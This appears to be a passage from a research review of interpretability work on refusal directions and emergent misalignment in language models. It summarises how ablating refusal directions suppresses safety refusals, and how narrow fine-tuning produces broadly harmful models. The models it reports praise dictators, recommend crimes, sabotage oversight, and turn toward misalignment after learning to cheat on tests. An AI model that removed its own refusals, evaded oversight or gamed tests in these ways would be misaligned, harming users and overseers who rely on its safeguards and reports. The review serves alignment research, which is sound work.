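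This supports Joad and colleagues' description of refusal as a single control knob. Adjusting it changes how much the model refuses but does little to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who wants a model to refuse more attacks therefore has to accept more needless refusals, and switching to another of the 11 directions barely improves this trade-off.

The choice of direction does affect the reason the model gives for refusing. On Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it answer all 25 harmful requests with a statement about its own nature or abilities, while the general safety direction made it give a safety reason for all 25. The effect was weaker on Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced safety reasons. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B, where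 directions for two refusal categories lay about 75 degrees apart. Adding one of them changed the wording of a refusal, but the model still refused. The paper covers only two categories and one model family.

Joad and colleagues tested whether the difference in style came from the topics of each category's prompts. They found that every category covered many topics. They also had a language model rewrite the prompts to keep the topic but change the expected kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 steered refusals cited a lack of ability, up from 6. Two of the six rewritings did not shift refusals towards the intended reason, and the three that aimed at safety reasons added only 4 to 7 refusals of the intended kind out of 50. The directions evidently track the reason for a refusal to some extent, but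 they are not fully separate from topic.

### A shared core

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions can have the same effect. These are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They looked for features that fire more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and concluded that refusal has a core of features shared by all 11 categories and a tail of specialised ones. Some features in the tail accompany terse replies such as "I don't understand", and others legal disclaimers. On this account, each category's direction is a different mixture of core and tail. Adding any of them activates the core, which produces the refusal, while the tail shapes its wording.

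Steering with just ten of these features per category reproduced the joint rise in refusal and over-refusal, and random features had much weaker effects. For each category and each of three layers in Gemma, Joad and colleagues also listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best separated the two groups of prompts. They report that between 878 and 893 features appear on all 11 lists. This conflicts with their pairwise counts, because some pairs of lists in every layer share fewer than 800 features, and any feature on all 11 lists must be shared by every pair. The overlap is still far larger than the 61 or so features that two random lists would share. However, lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refusals, so the successful steering is better evidence for a shared core than the overlap is.

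The shared features are also hard to interpret. A language model labelled them using the prompts that activated them most strongly, and it labelled one "writing harmful public messages". When the prompts were limited to requests that models cannot or should not simply answer, it labelled the same feature "unsupported media such as audio or images". The feature may represent something more general than either label, or the labels may mostly reflect the prompts supplied.

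### What remains after ablation

If every refusal depended on one core direction, removing that direction should stop all of them. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts and tested each category of request separately. Refusals of most safety and policy requests fell to near zero, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of unanswerable requests. Gemma had refused all of the test requests before the ablation. Afterwards it refused 45% of requests in each of three unanswerable categories and 34% in the fourth, incomplete requests, so the ablation stopped more than half of these refusals. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues selected prompts that Gemma refused, and the other two models might have answered some of them even without the ablation.

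Joad and colleagues then ablated a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories. In their main results, they report that this removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, and they infer a substantial common component. Their appendix shows that these figures come from the most effective of several ways of constructing the direction. The construction that draws on the categories in turn removed an average of only 35%, 38% and 46% in the same models, and its results varied with the sample of prompts, from 17% to 64% in Qwen. Even the most effective construction removed only 41% of Gemma's refusals of unanswerable requests, compared with 97% of its safety and policy refusals.

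A single direction can suppress many kinds of refusal at once, but how well it does so depends heavily on how it is estimated. In the test that pooled all categories, the safety category's own direction removed just 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Another safety-derived direction had nearly eliminated safety refusals in the test by category. An ablation may therefore fail because the direction was poorly estimated rather than because the behaviour has too many dimensions.

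*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in activations during over-refusal than during refusals of harmful requests. This might mean that controlling over-refusal takes more directions, or only that the harmless prompts that trigger it are more varied.

### One dimension or more than five

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of steering dimensionality, tried to count the directions an operator needs. Let S(k) be the share of attempts in which k directions produce the intended change and the text stays coherent. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if, for both addition and ablation,

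S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) while k is below t

S(k) ≈ S(t) once k reaches t or more

Control improves up to t directions and then levels off. Wang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions, extracted in three ways, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

Refusals that came from safety training met both conditions at t = 1. One direction was almost enough to make the models refuse harmless questions, and ablating one was enough to suppress refusal of harmful ones. Different extraction methods gave different directions with comparable effects, as one would expect from Wollschläger and colleagues' cones. (Many other behaviours also have interchangeable steering vectors.)

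Wang and colleagues produced the second kind of refusal by instructing the models to refuse every request, then asking questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Five directions did not control this behaviour. Ablation had little effect in Llama. It changed the refusals in Qwen, but ablating three or more directions also made the text less coherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

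These failures seem hard to square with a single mixed direction that suppresses refusals of many kinds. The two studies differ in several ways that could account for it:

| | Joad and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-safety refusals | Requests that are unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities | Questions accompanied by an order to refuse everything |
| Contrast behind the directions | Prompts that call for refusal, against harmless prompts | The same harmless question followed by a refusing or a willing answer |
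| Models | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B |
| Successful ablation | A classifier no longer judges the response a refusal | The response no longer refuses and is coherent |

The models are probably the least important difference between the studies, since both include a Llama 3 model of about the same size. Wang and colleagues' stricter measure of success, which counts incoherent text as a failure, matters more for Qwen. It cannot explain the Llama result, because that model still refused after ablation.

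The contrast sets also differ more basically in whether the model has already responded. Joad and colleagues compared prompts without responses, so their directions can reflect whatever leads the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues compared questions followed by finished answers, so their directions may partly represent that a refusal has already occurred. Removing such a representation need not affect the earlier decision to refuse. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the five directions from their contrast also failed to stop Llama from refusing plain harmful requests, although a single safety direction succeeded. The five evidently missed a direction that works, so their failure does not show that the behaviour needs more than five. A single direction from a better contrast might succeed even if a sixth from this one failed.

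A model declines an unanswerable question because of its training and the question itself, but when it declines to explain nuclear fission because the prompt told it to refuse everything, it is following an instruction. To suppress that refusal, an intervention would have to make the model disobey, and the relevant directions may govern obedience in general. Wang and colleagues built their directions from finished answers that did not include the instruction, so contrasting those answers revealed little about what caused the refusals in the test.

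Applying each study's directions to the other's prompts would distinguish between these explanations. If Joad and colleagues' mixed direction suppressed instructed refusals, the contrast set would be the likely cause. If it did not, but a direction for following instructions did, the two studies would have measured different behaviours that produce the same words.

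## Misalignment directions shared by different fine-tunes

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful on unrelated topics. Many different datasets cause it, so researchers can compare the resulting models, or fine-tunes. If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice shift a model along the same internal direction, one control might correct failures with different causes.

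### Insecure code and the educational control

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. Afterwards the models praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

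As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but had the user request it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, learning to write it cannot by itself explain the misalignment. One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model what kind of person writes its answers. Someone who hides security holes in another person's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing them for a class gives no reason to think so.

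Later experiments make this contrast less clear. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on both datasets and found more misaligned answers after the educational version (4.5% to 8.0%) than after insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The first training step did raise the model's preference for misaligned answers slightly more with insecure code than with educational code, but a first step on harmless chat raised it more than either. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models.

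### Misalignment from a single adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, obtained a stronger effect in open models by replacing the code with text. Their three datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues reached 40% misaligned answers with 99% coherence in 14-billion-parameter models. They also produced the effect in a half-billion-parameter model, and with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix.

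A rank-one update is enough to make a model broadly harmful. This suggests that the update selects something the model already contains, much as training 13 parameters can bring out an existing ability in mathematics.

Low-rank updates may favour broad misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Insecure code became more frequent as the rank increased, though unevenly. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so training relies instead on a malicious persona that the model already has and that also writes bad code.

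This pattern does not hold for every model size and dataset. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model showed little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, so a larger update does not prevent misalignment with that dataset.

### A direction that transfers

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked whether different fine-tunes become misaligned in the same way internally. They extracted a difference-in-means direction from the residual stream of a misaligned model. Accounts differ on what they compared to get it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say they compared the model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones, while Nadaf says they compared the misaligned model with the model it was fine-tuned from. Either way, finding the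 direction requires a misaligned model.

Misalignment directions from fine-tunes on different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. However, every fine-tune started from the same Qwen model, so the experiment cannot show that models trained from scratch would develop similar directions. Similar misaligned answers could also produce similar activations, whatever caused the answers.

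Nadaf made a related comparison with a stricter baseline, using the activation shifts from Turner and colleagues' three datasets. After Nadaf subtracted a component common to the shifts, their similarity averaged 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Random adapters have not learned to give advice, though, so fine-tunes on good medical, financial and sports advice would make a better baseline. They would show how much of the similarity comes from learning to give advice.

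The ablation results are stronger evidence, because they test whether the direction affects behaviour. According to Nadaf's summary of the study, Soligo and colleagues took the direction from layer 24 of one fine-tune. Removing it at every layer lowered that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone lowered them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes that had used different data and adapters reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Adding such a direction to the original model made it misaligned.

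Geometry partly explains the transfer. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, ablating one removes 0.8², or 64%, of the other's squared length, which could be enough to keep a model from giving misaligned answers. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the transfer fails between models trained on advice and models trained on insecure code. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that the success of a single direction does not rule out a representation with several dimensions. They also found separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

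Drake and Eberstadt measured much less overlap among four fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B, one on insecure code and the others on medical, financial and sports advice. They compared the directions after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally along every axis. Without this step, two directions can look alike merely because both point partly along the axes where all activations vary most. The financial and sports directions had a raw cosine of 0.57 but a whitened cosine of 0.04. The code and medical directions had the highest whitened cosine, at 0.27, and the other five pairs lay between 0.03 and 0.12. Retraining on code with new random seeds produced directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between training runs explains little of the difference between datasets.

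The four directions have a participation ratio of about 3.8, calculated from their six whitened cosines without first subtracting the directions' average. The ratio would be 4 if the directions were perpendicular and about 1.4 if every cosine were 0.8. Comparing cosines can therefore make misalignment look close to one-dimensional or close to four-dimensional. The raw cosine matters more for ablation, which acts on unwhitened activations. The whitened cosine is better for judging whether two fine-tunes have something specific in common.

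### Directions a model reads and directions it writes

Nadaf reports that the vector the rank-one adapter writes has a cosine of only 0.04 with the direction Soligo and colleagues extracted, so just 0.16% of the vector's squared length lies along that direction. One would expect the two to match if the adapter caused misalignment by moving the residual stream along one direction.

An adapter can cause a shift along a direction without writing along it. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the adapter adds b = (1, 0), and misaligned answers depend on the component along r̂ = (0, 1). Suppose also that the MLP in a later layer responds to a positive first entry by adding three times that entry to the second. Without the adapter, a token that starts at (0, 0) stays there. With the adapter, the token moves to (1, 0), and the MLP then moves it to (1, 3), which has a large component along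 r̂ even though b and r̂ are perpendicular. Ablating r̂ after the MLP returns the token to (1, 0) and stops the misaligned answers. Preventing the adapter from writing along r̂ has no effect, because the adapter writes only along b.

Nadaf distinguishes the directions that a weight update writes from those that later layers read. The evidence from Soligo and colleagues fits this account, though it also shows some direct overlap. The effects of the adapter's vector and of the extracted direction grew more alike as they passed through the network, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Removing the extracted direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, a substantial drop for such a small component. A cosine of 0.04 is also nearly three standard deviations above chance for a residual stream of that width.

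One read direction may therefore serve many different weight changes. Drake and Eberstadt found that the weight change from the full fine-tune on medical advice was far from low-rank. They rebuilt it from a limited number of its leading components and measured how much misalignment came back. The amount rose steadily as they added components, up to ranks in the hundreds, although ablating a single direction from the same model's activations more than halved the misalignment.

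Fine-tunes may also share some structure on the write side. Nadaf cites *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks updates overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. Common starting values can create some overlap unrelated to the tasks, as with the large collection of LoRA adapters that Kaushik and colleagues analysed.

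Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components instead. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, then ranked the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had less effect. Every model still gave some misaligned answers, so other components must contribute too, especially in the medical model.

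### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a wider range of training data and looked for more than one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other domains, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same domains did not. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

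To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed part of its pretraining data. This gave 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers and measured how much higher each feature's average activation was in the fine-tuned models. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten features were the most effective at producing misalignment.

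The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that have the model play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tunes reduced their misalignment. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned fine-tune from every aligned one in the comparison. Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or advice on what not to do.

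This explains how narrow training could have a broad effect. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more probable, and the character's other habits become stronger too. Some misaligned versions of o3-mini described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

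In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of features on four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results support the account from GPT-4o in other models, though tracing a feature to certain documents does not prove that the model learned it from them.

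Ten effective features do not mean that misalignment has ten dimensions, because any one of several may be enough to produce it, as with refusal. The features' directions are also much closer to each other than those of random features, though far from identical. But steering with different features had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Each fine-tune had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the mixture that any single feature produced.

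To test whether the toxic persona feature also governs other failures, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it became more likely to disable oversight and to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have. The toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that had not learned to cheat, and steering with it increased the sabotage of oversight. It did not increase the false confidence about tools, although a separate feature for deception did. A feature for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage the most. The toxic persona feature is therefore involved in several failures, but controlling it would not prevent them all.

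Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment by further training. They took a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning the misaligned model instead on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on secure code does more to undo what the model learned from the insecure code.

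### A subspace found before fine-tuning

The directions and features described so far came from comparisons that used misaligned models, so they may already have had the same role in the original model or taken it on during fine-tuning. Nadaf tried to settle which by extracting a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad advice. The work is a single-author preprint, and all its measurements come from this one model.

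The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over each answer, stacked the results from 12 pairs of descriptions, and kept the four leading directions. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, which gave one four-dimensional subspace per domain.

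The overlap between two subspaces is measured as an average of squared cosines, which ranges from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are identical. Here it averaged 0.513, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by only 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, but that baseline is very easy to beat because all four domains used the same contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, overlapped across domains even more, at 0.801. A more informative result is that the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, so the contrast between speakers was not mainly one of style.

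Nadaf then fixed the subspace and tested what happens when it is missing or added:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove it from the activations after fine-tuning | reduced by 36% | increased by 1.6% |
| Remove it from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | – |
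| Add it to the model before any fine-tuning | 0.0% → 45.4% | 0.0% |

The last result is the best evidence that the structure exists beforehand, because it involved no training on bad advice. Misalignment grew with the size of the addition, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. With the largest of these additions, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tune Nadaf used for comparison. Even larger additions made its answers incoherent.

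As with refusal, the success of addition shows that the subspace is enough to produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning always uses it. It also does not show when the model acquired the subspace. Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, so the structure may come from pretraining, instruction tuning, or both.

### Preventing misalignment and removing it

Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented every misaligned answer in the test, but the model also failed to learn the behaviour in the training data. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that had learned nothing from fine-tuning would also have given no misaligned answers elsewhere. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment score, so anything that made the model's answers better overall would have lowered both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the intervention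 prevented misalignment in particular or stopped the model from portraying a bad character at all.

The random control is also a weaker test than it seems, because a random subspace carries very little of what the model is computing, even with the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace. Nadaf did not test another subspace that the model uses equally heavily. The results do count against the explanation that prevention depends on the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant. The persona subspace overlaps with this direction, but prevention worked just as well after Nadaf removed the direction from the subspace.

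Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment by less but preserved more of the narrow behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter, ablating one persona direction on every forward pass, and then tested the model without the ablation. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% with the random ablation. So preventing broad misalignment does not always destroy the narrow behaviour. Writing insecure code may depend less on a malicious character than giving reckless advice does, which would make it easier to separate from broad misalignment.

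Removing misalignment directions after training gives less consistent results. Drake and Eberstadt ablated a fine-tune's own direction in the most effective band of layers, which reduced its misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it in all layers reduced them to 3.1% but made the text less coherent. Soligo and colleagues eliminated almost all the misalignment in their model by removing one direction, while Nadaf eliminated only about a third by removing a subspace. Soligo and colleagues took their direction from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer, whereas Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and removed it at three layers. Either difference could explain the gap. If the direction's source explains it, a control prepared before a failure appears may work less well than one derived from the failure.

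Nadaf's projection of the weight gradients had almost no effect, which makes sense if fine-tuning and the pretrained network write along different directions. The projection stops training from changing what the weight matrices write along the subspace, but they can still write along it as they did before fine-tuning. An update can therefore write along other directions and cause an unchanged part of a later layer to write along the subspace, as in the two-entry example. The comparison with activations is not exact, because Nadaf trained seven types of matrix in one experiment and only two in the other.

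Editing the finished weights did not work either. Nadaf's persona component made up only 0.3% of the size of a published fine-tune's weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce the broad misalignment. In another test, Nadaf edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write along the subspace, then added the subspace back directly. The model's preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same dose as before. This is partly expected, because the edit changes only what the matrices write, and later layers can still respond to what is added directly. All the edits also used the same method to translate the activation subspace into weights, so a better method might still work.

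Subtracting the persona direction during training can make a model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of that direction from its activations. Averaged over three training seeds, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering with random directions of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction.

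Suppose that giving the bad advice requires a component of 3 along the persona direction. Ordinary training would adjust the weights until they supply 3. If steering subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights must supply 7 to reach the required 3, and the model has a component of 7 once the steering stops. Ablation sets the component to zero however much the weights supply, so training doesn't push them to supply more. Chen and colleagues (2025) steered in the opposite direction, adding the unwanted direction during training and no longer adding it afterwards. In the example, adding 4 would already exceed the required 3, so training would not push the weights to supply a positive component.

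Which of these operations is safe may also depend on the data and the training method. Drake and Eberstadt's successful ablation during training used insecure code and a low-rank adapter, while their reversal used medical advice and full fine-tuning. They did not compare ablation and subtraction in the same training run, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the operation.

Milder constraints can fail because a model can still learn the behaviour in another way. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's direction, but the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf also cites Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who penalised features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned in a second pass through the training data. Knowing one direction that produces a behaviour is therefore not enough to stop a model from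 learning it if training can produce the same behaviour through other directions.

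## Misaligned fine-tunes that differ in direction and behaviour

The misalignment directions that agreed most closely across fine-tunes came from three datasets, on medicine, finance and sports. In all three, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives bad advice, so the agreement might depend on this shared format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues tested this on other kinds of datasets and found pairs of misaligned models whose directions are barely similar.

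### Advice and code

They fine-tuned two open 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on several datasets and extracted a difference-in-means direction from each resulting model. One dataset contains nothing harmful. Its assistant merely professes unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, although Woodruff had found in 2025 that training on it causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the conversations as programming tasks, so that the model learns to complete a function that returns the same odd preference. The cosines between the resulting directions were as follows:

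| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
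| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The bad medical advice and odd musical tastes datasets have little in common except that both consist of conversations, yet their directions are as similar as those of two advice datasets. The directions for medical advice and insecure code are close to perpendicular at every layer. By Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines, however, medical advice and insecure code were the most similar of six pairs. They used Qwen rather than Olmo and a different measure, so it remains unclear how far apart the directions for these two datasets are in general.

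Li, Dai and colleagues then ablated directions at layer 32 of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Answers both misaligned and coherent |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

The insecure-code and medical directions have a cosine of −0.04, so ablating the first removes only 0.16% of the second's squared length. On geometry alone, we would expect almost no change in the medical model's behaviour, yet the ablation more than tripled its misalignment. This may be because ablation sets a component to zero, which raises it if it was negative. For example, if the medical model's activations normally have a component of −2 along the insecure-code direction, and a larger component makes misaligned answers more likely, then ablation pushes the model towards misalignment. The ablation may instead have made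 more answers coherent enough to count. Li, Dai and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction at the same layer, and they tested only one such pair of models. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about reusing a control from one misaligned model on another.

### The same content in another format

Earlier studies had found that training on bad advice makes models more misaligned than training on insecure code does, and leaves their answers more coherent. Li, Dai and colleagues asked whether the format of the data could explain this. They rewrote the advice as code and the code as conversations, keeping the content the same. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a function with fields for a new exercise routine and dietary supplements, and flawed code for checking web addresses became a conversation in which the assistant recommends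 the flawed check.

The code format produced less misalignment than the advice format for the same content, with an average decrease of 52.5%. The test questions are conversational, so they resemble the advice format more closely. A model trained on code could therefore be seriously misaligned in programming-like situations and still look fairly safe in the standard test.

### Distance from the training data

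This suggests a general rule, that misalignment appears mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. To test it, Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, and kept to prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They ran each prompt through the original model, before any fine-tuning, and measured its distance from the average activation μ of the training prompts:

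distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

They then fine-tuned the model and had a language model grade its answers for evilness from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the grades in groups of at most 20. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07).

The correlation of −0.73 was calculated across groups of 20 prompts, which makes the rule look more precise than it is. Averaging removes most of the variation that distance does not explain. With a linear trend and independent noise, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts would produce −0.73 across groups. Li, Dai and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the relation held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts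 also lie closer to the training data, so part of the effect may come from open-endedness. Li, Dai and colleagues found no strong relation of this kind for insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues also appended one or a few random tokens to the eight standard test questions, and the average evilness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points between variants of the same question. Neither distance nor the usual misalignment direction predicted these differences reliably. A direction fitted to each fine-tune's own evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The need to refit the direction for each fine-tune is further evidence that the fine-tunes differ.

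They draw a stronger conclusion, that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona, by comparing the fine-tuned models with models simply instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 under the evil instruction. However, the correlations under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the correlation was as strong under the evil instruction as after fine-tuning, so the comparison does not clearly distinguish the effects of the two.

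### Misalignment from harmless data

Similarity between prompts can also spread a fault when the training data contains no bad behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on advice that is sound in its own setting. In one dataset, the assistant recommends that researchers keep their data so that others can reproduce the results. After training on it, the models were more likely to recommend that a mobile app keep its users' private data. A second dataset covered the selection of farm animals by sex, and its test questions were about fairness between men and women. A third contained factual accounts of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and its test questions were about human safety.

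Misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The misalignment mostly stayed in the matching domain. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave more than 2.0% misaligned answers.

For each domain, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Steering the original model with the resulting vector produced more misaligned answers than steering with a random vector. The three directions were nearly perpendicular. Bakman and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector in these models. These fine-tunes never became broadly misaligned, so the result is consistent with the convergent direction. But it shows that a model can acquire serious faults that have separate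 directions, and a control for broad misalignment would probably miss them.

The attempts to correct the privacy fault support this. Adding 500 to 4,000 examples of general safety data to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce the fault, but as few as 50 good examples about privacy returned it to its original rate. Using such specific examples requires knowing in advance which domain is at risk.

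Bakman and colleagues attribute the spread to similar activations, which fits the relation with distance. In a single linear layer, a weight change ΔW shifts the output for an activation h by ΔWh, so two prompts with similar activations receive similar shifts. Their training and test questions had similar activations in the original model, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. To test the explanation, they subtracted a multiple of the average test-question activation from the activations of every training question during fine-tuning. This made the two sets less similar, and misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models also learned the training data a little less well (a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, from a starting value of 3.99), which may account for some of the reduction. The result is still better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the similarity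 themselves.

### Shared attention heads

Fine-tunes on similar data seem to share internal components as well as directions. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their medical, financial and sports models, and the same three heads were in the top five for all three. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, since two random lists of five would share 0.07 heads on average. The complete rankings had correlations of 0.46 to 0.60.

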